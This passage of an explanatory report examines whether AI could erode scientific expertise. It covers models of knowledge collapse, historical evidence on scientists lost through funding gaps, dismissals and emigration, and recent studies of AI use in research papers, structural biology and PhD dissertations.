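In Ide's model, experts pass on everything they know to the people beside them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead models knowledge that spreads to everybody. In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge needed to interpret it.

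People acquire general knowledge and knowledge of a particular case through the same effort. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult patient learns about that patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. Learning about the patient benefits the doctor, while the addition to general knowledge mostly helps others. Because each person's addition is tiny, nobody takes it into account when deciding how hard to work. In the model, AI gives advice about the particular case, so it replaces the learning that people had a private reason to do. They make less effort, so they also add less to general knowledge.

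General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and new treatments appear. If X is the current stock, P is what this period's effort adds and D is the speed at which the world changes, then

next period's stock = 1 / (D + 1/(X + P))

When the stock, X, is small, the effort needed to keep it steady is roughly proportional to X², and the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. The reward depends on X because knowledge of one's own case is less useful to someone who lacks the general picture. How much effort people make depends on how strongly they respond to the reward, which is called the elasticity of effort.

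Suppose the stock of knowledge falls to a quarter of its previous level. The reward halves, and the effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a sixteenth. Knowledge then recovers only if the elasticity is below 4. At an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so knowledge grows back. At an elasticity of 6, they cut it to one sixty-fourth, which is too little, so knowledge and the reward both shrink further.

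In the basic model, collapse becomes inevitable when two conditions hold together:

1. **The elasticity of effort is above 4.** Otherwise more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but does not drive it to zero at any finite level of accuracy.
2. **AI's accuracy is above a critical threshold.** General knowledge then disappears in the long run, however much society had at the start.

If the elasticity is above 4 but AI is less accurate than the threshold, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it. The amount it needs rises as AI becomes more accurate. A high level of knowledge remains sustainable right up to the threshold, so the danger can be hard to see in advance. Better sharing of human discoveries raises the threshold, but with strongly diminishing returns. Once the pool of people sharing their knowledge is large, each tenfold increase in its size raises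 the threshold by only a fixed amount.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. They derive a two-phase policy for cases where effort is highly elastic. A regulator first withholds AI's case-specific advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows the advice permanently, but adds noise to cap its accuracy at the level that maximises welfare. Society can skip the first phase if it already has enough general knowledge, and the cap has no effect if AI is already less accurate than that level. The policy has to start before general knowledge falls so far that it would not recover even without AI.

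### The case against knowledge collapse

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the people in the model are identical, that each generation disappears before the next arrives, and that nobody's main job is to look after general knowledge. Robbins compares the people missing from the model to grandmothers, who in many societies spend their later years passing on what they know. Senior practitioners who correct errors and maintain standards are not working for the private reward that AI removes. Even a small group of them would keep supplying some knowledge when everybody else stopped, so zero general knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

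Acemoglu and colleagues' own mathematics supports Robbins on this, since any steady source of knowledge that does not depend on ordinary effort rules out total collapse. Society may still have very little knowledge, though, and more accurate AI still reduces it. Robbins's solution also depends on a continuing supply of experienced people. Today's senior scientists were once novices with ordinary incentives, and if no successors train, the protection lasts only until the current generation retires.

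Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticize the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. They add that people may spend the effort AI saves them on harder problems, which could increase shared knowledge. They also note that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends, and they consider the proposed cap on accuracy politically infeasible.

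Acemoglu and colleagues address the first of these points in two extensions of their model. In one, better AI also pools human discoveries more effectively, but general knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless the pooling improves very quickly. In the other, AI discovers general knowledge by itself. This keeps knowledge from reaching zero, and society can end up knowing a great deal if AI discovers enough. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, such as in formal proof. AI now solves open research problems in mathematics, so the basic model's assumption is already wrong for that field.

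In the model, however, general knowledge helps because people can use it to interpret their own problems, so a collection of correct proofs does not quite qualify. If AI produces proofs that few mathematicians understand, the number of known results increases, but the human ability to choose among them may not. For questions about research capacity, the model applies to what people understand, so AI's discoveries count only to the extent that somebody learns from them.

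Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that is consistent with this mechanism. It found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved these discussions to private chats and company websites, where the knowledge is harder to see but not necessarily lost. Data from one website is also weak evidence of how much scientists would reduce their effort.

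Science is better protected than most of the activities in the model. Scientists build careers on what they add to public knowledge, so they receive a private reward for it. Training requirements also help. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) suggests that learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, where AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it. But a PhD programme can require five years of attendance without ensuring that the student, rather than the AI, does the thinking.

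The parts of science most like Stack Overflow are those that bring little credit, such as maintaining shared software, reviewing papers and explaining why a method failed. Scientists often do this work while solving their own problems. If AI solves those problems for them, the work could disappear even while publications increase. This is a more plausible danger for science than the loss of all general knowledge. Capping AI's accuracy to prevent it would also make AI less useful for finding drugs and checking results.

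### What if AI can teach?

The experts in Garicano and Rayo's model and in Ide's are human, and neither model, in its basic form, allows a novice to learn the trade from AI. Yet AI already helps beginners more than experienced workers in some jobs. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of customer-support agents in which the least experienced gained the most from an AI assistant. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes an "AI apprenticeship paradox" in which the people whom AI can help most are often those who would traditionally have learned by doing the tasks it automates.

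An AI that taught well would considerably change the models' conclusions. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert loses money by giving away the knowledge that lifts a novice above AI's level. If AI or a university supplied that knowledge, the novice could arrive ready to do useful work. Rayo recommends that universities aim for this by teaching general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. If AI could teach everything the expert knows, experts would have nothing to sell and apprenticeships would end, but expertise would survive. The model shows only how the training market can collapse, which can happen without the skill being lost.

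Ide attributes the damage to a scarcity of good teachers. An AI system that could pass on a leading scientist's judgment to every student would remove that scarcity, and which laboratory a student joined would matter less. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the effect depends on how people use the system. Advice about a particular case gives them less reason to learn, while a good explanation of the underlying principles makes further learning more worthwhile.

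Much of what junior researchers need is tacit, however, and AI learns largely from what people have written down. It may still pick up some tacit skill from examples, as it has in mathematics, but having a skill doesn't guarantee being able to teach it. The student also has to do some of the work. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* argues that people gain lasting understanding through "productive struggle", which includes making mistakes and explaining them, and that AI interrupts this process when it replaces the student's effort. A patient AI tutor could demand that effort, but the student can usually open another window and ask for the answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether people still learn under those conditions, because all three models assume an answer.

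## What happened when scientists lost their funding or their colleagues

Scientists have lost grants, jobs and colleagues many times for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists have measured the effects in several of these cases. Their results are mainly relevant to the argument's third claim, that a loss of scientists is slow or impossible to reverse.

### Three ways a loss can last

A temporary shock can do lasting damage because the people who left never come back, fewer people entered the field during the shock, or those who would have taught the next generation are gone.

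A temporary drop in recruitment can leave a field short of scientists for decades. A hypothetical field that 100 people enter each year, each working for 30 years, has 3,000 scientists. If entry halves for five years, the field ends up 250 scientists short. Even if entry then returns to normal, the shortage stays at 250 for another 25 years. It closes only over the following five, when the missing scientists would have retired.

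The 8 percent shortfall is concentrated in one age group. Twenty years after the shock began, the field has only half the usual number of scientists with 15 to 20 years' experience, a stage at which many would be running laboratories. Admitting 150 people a year for five years would restore the total number of scientists but not the missing experience. Growth on nearly that scale followed the doubling of the NIH budget.

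Extra recruitment requires teachers, however, so whether a field recovers from a gap in recruitment depends on how much spare teaching capacity it has. Suppose that the scientists in this field train students only between the tenth and twentieth years of their careers, and that each trains one successor. Fifteen years after the shock began, the field has 750 teachers instead of 1,000. If each takes no more students than before, entry drops to 75 a year, and later there are fewer scientists to train the next generation. The field never recovers, and eventually settles at about 2,500 scientists. To prevent this, the remaining teachers would each have to take a third more students when the shortage is at its worst.

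### A few months without a grant

Late grants provide the best evidence on whether people who leave come back. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied the R01, the NIH's most common research grant. Biomedical scientists generally need one to run an independent laboratory. An R01 lasts four or five years, after which the principal investigator can apply to renew it. The study includes only grants that the NIH renewed, so every laboratory eventually got its money. But about one in five waited more than 30 days, and half of those waits were shorter than three months.

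Tham and colleagues used university payment records to see who worked in each laboratory, and US tax records to follow those people for five years. The main sample has about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had only one R01 grant. The researchers compared staff in laboratories whose grant arrived late with staff in laboratories whose grant was due for renewal in the same year and arrived on time. Employment in the two groups had followed similar trends before the renewal. The laboratories were also similar in size, staffing and funding, though those with late grants had published slightly more.

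Some staff left even when the grant came on time. The share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2 percent in the year before renewal to 12.3 percent five years after it. A late grant added 3 percentage points, or nearly 40 percent of that rise, and the difference lasted for all five years. Among junior researchers, a late grant added 6.1 points. Faculty, who tend to have permanent contracts, showed no effect.

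A person with no US earnings may have stopped working or moved abroad. Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census to tell the two apart, and found that slightly more than half of the additional people without US earnings no longer lived in the United States, including 70 percent of those who were junior researchers. Few seem to have continued in research elsewhere, since people who were publishing nothing made up 87 percent of the increase, and 96 percent among junior researchers. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 percent less than comparable colleagues whose grants had arrived on time, so the delays did not simply push people into better-paid jobs in industry.

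A delay of a few months thus had effects that lasted at least five years, which is hysteresis on a small scale. The estimate of 3 points is uncertain, with a margin of error from less than 1 point to more than 5. Most people in the affected laboratories stayed in work. For staff as a whole, the gap in university employment closed after about two years because people in the other laboratories also left, but later. After that, the remaining gap was mainly in American jobs outside universities.

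Laboratories with more than one R01 showed no effect, presumably because the principal investigator could move salaries to another grant. Those with a single grant had little other money, and investigators said in interviews that emergency funds from universities were usually too small to keep staff. Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. The damage seems to happen quickly, when people unsure of their next salary look for another job.

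### Small grants after the Soviet collapse

A far larger shock suggests that keeping scientists can be cheap. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, public funding for research almost disappeared, and some scientists' pay fell to a few dollars a month. Many leading scientists emigrated and thousands of others left science altogether, according to a working paper by Dezhina and Graham (2002). In 1993, a foundation created by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist who had published three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. More than 28,000 people received these grants. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) found that the money persuaded many to stay in science and had lasting effects.

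The eligibility rule created a natural comparison group of scientists who just missed the cutoff. If two scientists each had three suitable papers, but one's earliest dated from 1988 and the other's from 1987, only the first could get the money. In a 2011 draft, Ganguli estimated that scientists who just missed the cutoff published about 3.5 papers each between 1994 and 2002, and that the grant raised this by 4.8 papers. About half of those who just missed out were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. By Ganguli's rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each additional paper.

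These estimates are less certain than they look because they depend on a large adjustment. Many eligible scientists never applied and the surviving records are imperfect, so meeting the rule raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the grant itself, Ganguli therefore had to multiply a modest difference between scientists just above and just below the cutoff by more than six. A simpler comparison of the two groups, regardless of who received the money, shows that eligible scientists published 20 percent more papers a year.

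The grant kept people in science only outside Moscow. Scientists in Moscow had more job options and other sources of research money, and the grant did not affect whether they kept publishing. It did make those who continued much less likely to emigrate. An American postdoc with offers from AI companies is more like the Moscow scientists, so small payments might do little to keep that person in science.

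The scientists near the cutoff were also well established, having published their first papers about 17 years earlier. Ganguli had less information about junior researchers. The foundation gave a further $1,000 to the teams of about 2,000 top scientists, but the names of the team members have not survived, so Ganguli looked at the scientists' recent co-authors who had published only one paper. In the first four years, those whose team leader had won the money were 12 percentage points more likely to keep publishing than similar co-authors of other leaders. The difference then disappeared. The sample had only 456 people, so this is weak evidence that a single payment may delay a young scientist's departure without preventing it.

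### When the teachers are gone

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these two losses. Some departments lost many scientists and others few or none, and bomb damage was similarly uneven, so the less affected departments show what would probably have happened to the others without these losses.

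When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Losing leading scientists was especially harmful.

This is the strongest historical evidence that money alone does not quickly restore a research group, but it concerns individual departments. Many of the dismissed scientists continued working abroad, so science as a whole lost less than German universities did. Research also relies much more on expensive equipment today, so a bombed laboratory might now take longer to recover.

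The effect on students may help to explain why the damage lasted. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, summarises two of Waldinger's earlier studies of the same dismissals. Doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left, but the colleagues who stayed behind became no less productive. A plausible explanation is that students depend more on their supervisors than trained scientists do on brilliant colleagues. However, Borjas and Doran also cite a study in which the co-authors of leading scientists became much less productive after those scientists died.

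*War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that Ukrainian scientists are publishing about 10 percent fewer papers because of the war and that 22 percent of top universities have suffered physical destruction. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists now publish with a foreign affiliation. If the German pattern holds, Ukraine will have more trouble replacing the scientists it loses than rebuilding its universities' buildings.

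### Who fills the gap

A scientist lost to one country often moves to another. Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, including 336 who went to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for the mathematicians who never left. Soviet mathematics therefore lost far more than the 9 percent measured by head count, and other countries gained some of its best people.

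But American mathematics barely grew. Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had worked on subjects popular in the Soviet Union, such as differential equations, with those who had worked on subjects few Soviets studied, such as statistics. An American whose earlier work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work was unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in those years. But a perfect match is an extreme case, and on a scale where it would score 1, the highest score among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. Some mathematicians in the affected fields moved to less prestigious universities and others stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the drop in Americans' output.

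Borjas and Doran attribute this displacement to the limited number of faculty jobs and limited space in journals. In 1991, when unusually many immigrants were looking for academic posts, unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent. The same limits could make it easier to recover from a loss. American science trains many more people than it promotes, so when a professor leaves, a capable postdoc is usually waiting for the job. On this view, losing scientists does less harm than their number suggests. But no postdoc can move up if the university closes the post or the laboratory spends the salary on computing.

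The loss of a dominant figure can even help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared each scientist's narrow fields with similar fields whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, but other scientists published more. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the average increase at 8.6 percent.

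Many of the new papers came from scientists who had not previously worked in the field. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders appear to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the leading scientists, rather than because those scientists kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Fewer newcomers arrived where the dead scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

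This finding seriously challenges the idea that a field needs to keep its existing experts. It also shows that people can move into a field without having learned it from its leader, which would make the gap in the illustration easier to fill. But each death removed one person from one small field while the rest of biomedicine carried on, and the newcomers had trained as researchers elsewhere. If neighbouring fields were shrinking too, fewer people would be available to move. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying the result to subjects that are organised differently, including pure mathematics, where AI has advanced furthest.

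### Departures from American science since 2025

The United States is now going through its own funding shock. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay and colleagues report that the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in NIH and National Science Foundation grants in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. The NIH had largely caught up with its normal spending by the end of the fiscal year, but it funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its annual average over the previous decade. A new policy required it to pay for several years of a project upfront, which left less money for other applicants. At the National Cancer Institute, the success rate for applications fell from about one in 10 to one in 25.

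The NIH has so far avoided the 39 percent cut that the administration proposed for fiscal 2026. KFF Health News' *Six Federal Scientists Run Out by Trump Talk About the Work* gives the agency's budget for that year as $48.7 billion. The number of laboratories without a grant may matter more than the total budget, because Tham and colleagues found that when one grant was delayed, a laboratory's other grants could protect its staff. A terminated grant could do more harm than a delayed one, because the money never arrives.

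The clearest official count of departures covers the NIH's own staff. According to federal data reported by KFF Health News, about 4,400 people have left, more than a fifth of the workforce. The agency now has about 17,100 employees, the fewest in at least two decades. Roughly four in five of those who left retired, resigned, moved to another job or reached the end of an appointment, rather than being fired. The health department described the change as a return to pre-pandemic staffing. That is roughly accurate, since the NIH had about 17,700 employees in fiscal 2019, but the total does not measure how much experience the agency lost.

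It also doesn't show how many of these people were scientists or how many have given up research. Individual cases suggest that some have. Daniel Dulebohn, who spent nearly two decades at an NIH laboratory in Montana, operated molecule-analysing equipment that few other people know how to use. He left in September 2025 and is considering a career in real estate. Jennifer Troyer, who ran a division that oversees grants for human genome research, estimates that it lost about two-thirds of its staff in 2025. Such losses could lead to more, because an agency with too few people to process grants will probably pay more of them late.

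Nobody has a comparable count for universities. Ramakrishnan cites American Institute of Physics figures showing that 2025 physics PhD graduates left the US at the highest rate in 30 years. Many of these graduates came from abroad, so visa policy may explain part of the increase. A business coalition that supports federal research funding reported in April 2026 that more than half of US states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, but this does not show how many people moved.

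The scientists in these accounts blame delayed grants, political interference and worsening working conditions, not AI. Their departures help show how people respond when support falls, but are not a sign that automation has reduced demand for scientists. In a few years, it may also be possible to tell how many returned.

### What changes when a machine can do the work

In all of these cases, scientists lost money, posts or colleagues while their skills were still in demand. Automation could also take away support, and junior researchers would again be the least protected. But no machine could replace the scientists who left Germany, the Soviet Union or an American laboratory whose grant was late. Principal investigators told Tham and colleagues that they regretted losing "really good people", and a laboratory had good reason to hire again once its delayed grant arrived. If AI can do the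 same work, laboratories may not rehire when funding returns, so the loss of scientists could last longer than it did in these cases.

On the other hand, losing scientists might matter less if AI can do their work. Waldinger could measure the harm to German departments because their output fell, but a laboratory that replaces people with AI may produce more than before. Its publication record would then not show whether anyone there could still judge the results. The historical evidence also doesn't show whether society would still need those people, because in the past only human scientists could do the work.

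The closest parallel to AI replacing scientists is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States. They did the same work as many Americans, often better, and took some of the available posts, while total output hardly changed. But they could also teach, and Borjas and Doran found that the newcomers' students later became more productive than other students at the same universities. If an AI system displaced the same Americans, fewer people would be left to train new mathematicians, unless the AI could also teach.

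Emigration would also protect scientists less. A Soviet mathematician could look for a post in Boston or Tel Aviv, but AI is becoming available in every country at about the same time. A government could still attract scientists by paying for human research that others had stopped funding, as Finland and France are now doing with researchers from the United States. That would preserve some of the world's research capacity, but it would not help the countries the scientists left.

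Automation may also give more warning than a dismissal or a missed grant payment. A student who reads that AI can prove theorems can choose another career before spending years on a PhD. That is better for the student than losing a job at 35, but the field still loses a future scientist. Tham and colleagues, Ganguli, and Waldinger mainly followed people who had already entered research. If AI discourages people from starting, most of the loss will be cohorts who never enter the field, and none of these studies measured how long a field takes to recover from that.

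## Career and publication records since AI entered research

Economists studied the Soviet collapse decades after it happened, but large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have been in wide use for only about four years. Most students who began a PhD after ChatGPT appeared are still working on it. The available records cover millions of papers and hundreds of thousands of careers, but nobody assigned AI to these scientists at random, so those who use it may have differed from their colleagues before they adopted it.

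### Do scientists who use AI get ahead?

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked its answers against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75 percent of the total. The study excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of using them.

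Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also led their first project sooner, after an average of 7.33 years compared with 8.70 for the others. Hao and colleagues treat the last author of a paper as its leader, which is the convention in most of these fields.

Some of this advantage would appear even if using AI had no effect. The study counts anyone who has published at least one AI paper as a user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI. Someone with three papers would then have a 2 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance. The users would look much more productive than everyone else.

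Hao and colleagues tried to account for selection by matching 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had received similar numbers of citations by then but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61 percent more papers a year and receiving 24.45 percent more citations. The publication advantage is much smaller than the threefold one, and it may still be too high, because matching on citations cannot account for ambition or a well-equipped laboratory.

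The earlier promotions are also hard to interpret. The 1.37-year figure comes from fitting one average waiting time to each group. AI papers are concentrated in recent years, so the AI users probably began their careers later, and a dataset that ends in 2025 cannot include the slow promotions of people who started recently. That alone would make their average wait look shorter. AI users were also more likely to become leaders, but the difference was significant in only four of the six fields, even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.2).

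Most of the period that Hao and colleagues studied predates today's AI agents. The most common methods in these papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which scientists had to learn to train and apply. Mastering them gave a biologist in 2016 a rare skill, but a student who hands an analysis to an agent in 2026 may gain no skill from it. Hao and colleagues found the same patterns in the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 but could not repeat the career analysis because those careers were still too short.

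### Fewer junior authors and a narrower range of topics

AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The average number of established scientists differed much less, at 3.58 and 4.01. AI replacing the work of junior researchers could explain this pattern, but so could scientists using AI more often in projects that analyse existing data and need few people to do lab work.

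As in the economic models of laboratory hiring, fewer junior authors per paper need not mean fewer junior researchers. A leader who published three times as many papers, each with 1.99 junior authors, would give junior researchers about twice as many chances to take part. If AI raised the number of papers by only 10 percent, as in the matched comparison, they would have about a quarter fewer chances. The effect on junior researchers therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how much AI raises output, which is the figure that selection distorts most.

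Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics the papers covered. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then repeatedly drew batches of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others. The AI batches typically covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

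Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so their result does not establish that science as a whole has become narrower. The best explanation they found is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. AI use was higher in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this relationship grew stronger with each generation of AI. The effect on careers could matter more than the modest loss of range. If AI helps young scientists advance mainly in data-rich topics, fewer may choose to become experts in other topics.

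### Larger teams in grant proposals, smaller ones in papers

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied applications to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected. Here, by contrast, projects that used AI had larger teams, devoted more of their resources to people and covered a wider set of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

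A proposal shows whom scientists want to pay, which is close to the meaning of "demand" in the argument's first claim. But applicants with ambitious plans may be more likely both to use AI and to ask for a large team, and rejected proposals create no jobs.

In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text in 144,930 papers from the PLoS and Nature journals had been modified by AI. They found that AI-assisted writing was associated with smaller and less experienced teams, though the link with team size was weaker in the Nature journals. Their estimates also reflect professional editing and authors' command of English, and were above zero even before ChatGPT existed. They excluded single-author papers, so they would miss any case in which AI had replaced the rest of the team.

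In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied how research teams divide their work, using author contribution statements from 117,211 papers published in the journal *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. These statements list what each author did, using 14 standard roles such as software, formal analysis and supervision. Compared with the trend before ChatGPT's release, fewer people shared each task afterward, especially in forming ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Each author also performed a narrower range of tasks, which overlapped less with those of their coauthors.

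This pattern is compatible with larger teams in proposals, because a project may take on more kinds of work, and more specialists to do it, while needing fewer people for each part. That could also explain why Fourie found no clear effect on team size.

Less overlap could harm training even if the number of junior researchers stays the same, because students who work alone with an AI system have fewer chances to learn judgment from a postdoc. The changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before. Long-standing teams changed little, so the effect may grow as old collaborations end.

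But *PLOS ONE* is only one journal, and the statements do not show which authors used AI. ChatGPT also became available to everybody at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Other changes after 2022, such as in the mix of papers submitted to the journal, could have contributed.

### What AlphaFold did to structural biology

AlphaFold is a better test because its effect on one field was sudden and easy to date. In July 2021, predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available. Solving one structure by experiment took years and cost about $100,000, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*. The specialists who did this work had good reason to worry about their jobs.

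Yet Hill and Stein found that experiments continued at almost the same rate. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of their study, reports little sign of experimenters moving to the proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly, as would be expected if AI had taken over the easy cases. They used the predictions as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data. For proteins with no similar structure already solved, the share of studies that used such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of 2024, more than half of these structures relied on one derived from AlphaFold.

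Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found an even stronger complementary effect. They compared 530,495 proteins by how well AlphaFold predicted them. For proteins fully covered by usable predictions, the number of experimental structures added to the public database rose by 41 percent, and follow-up structures of proteins already studied rose by 64 percent. This does not necessarily contradict Hill and Stein's flat total, because Mohnen and Gans measured differences between proteins, and part of the increase may have come from scientists who would otherwise have studied other proteins.

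The AI tool encouraged experimenters to work on proteins closer to existing knowledge, a shift similar to that of the AI users in Hao's data. But it encouraged biologists who use structures to work on less familiar proteins, whose structures nobody had solved before. Early-stage drug research had not yet shifted towards the newly predicted proteins.

This is good evidence against the idea that automating a field's central task makes its specialists redundant. It is weaker evidence about today's agents, which can also analyse data and draft the paper. Counts of structures and papers also don't measure how many students a laboratory trained, but Cavalli's finding that generalist groups shrank while specialist ones grew suggests that a field can change a lot even when the total stays steady.

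### AI writing in PhD dissertations

The most direct evidence on junior researchers comes from Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*. They collected dissertation abstracts from about 226,000 people, nearly all of those who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial service that detects AI-written text, and used a sample of full dissertations to confirm that AI writing in the abstract was a good sign of AI writing in the rest. They then found the graduates' later jobs on LinkedIn.

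AI writing was absent from abstracts before 2023. It appeared in 1.7 percent of them that year, 18.8 percent in 2025 and 29.4 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "PhD students who write their theses with AI are unlikely to stay in academia". The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36 percent. Gross says that Pangram classified 90 percent of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, which light editing would not easily explain.

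Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Even if all of those disclosures were in dissertations that Pangram flagged, no more than about one in six of the students with flagged dissertations disclosed using AI. Few universities have AI rules that explicitly cover dissertation research. Examiners often cannot tell from a dissertation how much of the reasoning is the student's own.

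AI writing appears to be spreading more slowly in philosophy. Weinberg persuaded the same team to check philosophy dissertations. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that they found AI writing in 1.3 percent of those from 2024, 7.8 percent from 2025 and 11.1 percent of those analysed so far from 2026. The comparison with the team's earlier results is rough because this analysis used a newer version of Pangram. Weinberg worries that deans may ask why they should pay for years of work if AI can help a student finish a dissertation in months or less. That could lead universities to fund fewer years of training.

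Students with AI-written dissertations were also less likely to enter academic research than others from the same programme and year, and more likely to go into industry. The pattern was strongest among students from the United States. Among graduates with an American bachelor's degree, AI users were 17 percent less likely to take an academic job and 16 percent more likely to take one in industry. These are relative differences, so if 40 of every 100 non-users entered academia, about 33 of every 100 users would.

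Gross suspects that students who let AI construct their arguments may not develop the critical thinking that comes from doing it themselves. That may be true, but the career figures would look much the same if nobody had lost any skill, for several reasons:

- **Students had already chosen industry.** Someone who expects to leave academia has less reason to polish a dissertation that a future employer will never read. Gross raises this possibility too.
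- **Their research area offered better jobs outside universities.** A programme can include both computational and experimental laboratories. Students in the former may use AI more and also receive more offers from companies.
- **They were short of time.** A student with a job offer and a starting date may use AI to finish quickly, having already done the research.
- **They were weaker researchers before they used AI.** Struggling students may rely on it more, in which case AI would be a sign of the difficulty and not its cause.

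Pay and working conditions also draw people out of academia, but AI users and non-users both face them, so they can explain the difference between the two groups only if they matter more to one. The same applies to the 2025 federal funding cuts, because Gross and colleagues compared people who graduated from the same programme in the same year.

The link between AI writing and careers was weaker among graduates who had studied abroad before their PhD. Many of them probably used AI to improve their English, which would not necessarily reduce how much science they learned. That could explain the weaker link, but so could visa rules, which may limit their choice of jobs.

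The career results are based on early users of AI. If graduates were spread evenly over the years, about 500 in 2023 had AI-written abstracts, compared with more than 5,000 in 2025. Students who used AI when it was still unusual may differ from those who use it now that nearly a third of their classmates do. Job titles also can't separate lost skill from career choice. To do that, researchers would need to measure each student's ability before they used AI and again after the PhD.

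### Who enters, and who leaves

Evidence that AI is reducing entry-level jobs comes mostly from outside science. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined US payroll records from the company ADP. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations did not show a similar decline.

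Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so many firms would have cut recruitment anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they exclude technology companies. These checks make a general downturn an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out other reasons for firms to stop hiring beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Both studies mostly predate agents that can work for hours without help.

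Even if AI did cause the American decline, it could either reduce or increase the number of people training as scientists. Graduates who see no future in research may avoid a PhD. But a PhD stipend becomes more attractive when companies stop hiring graduates, so a poor job market for programmers could temporarily increase the number of applicants.

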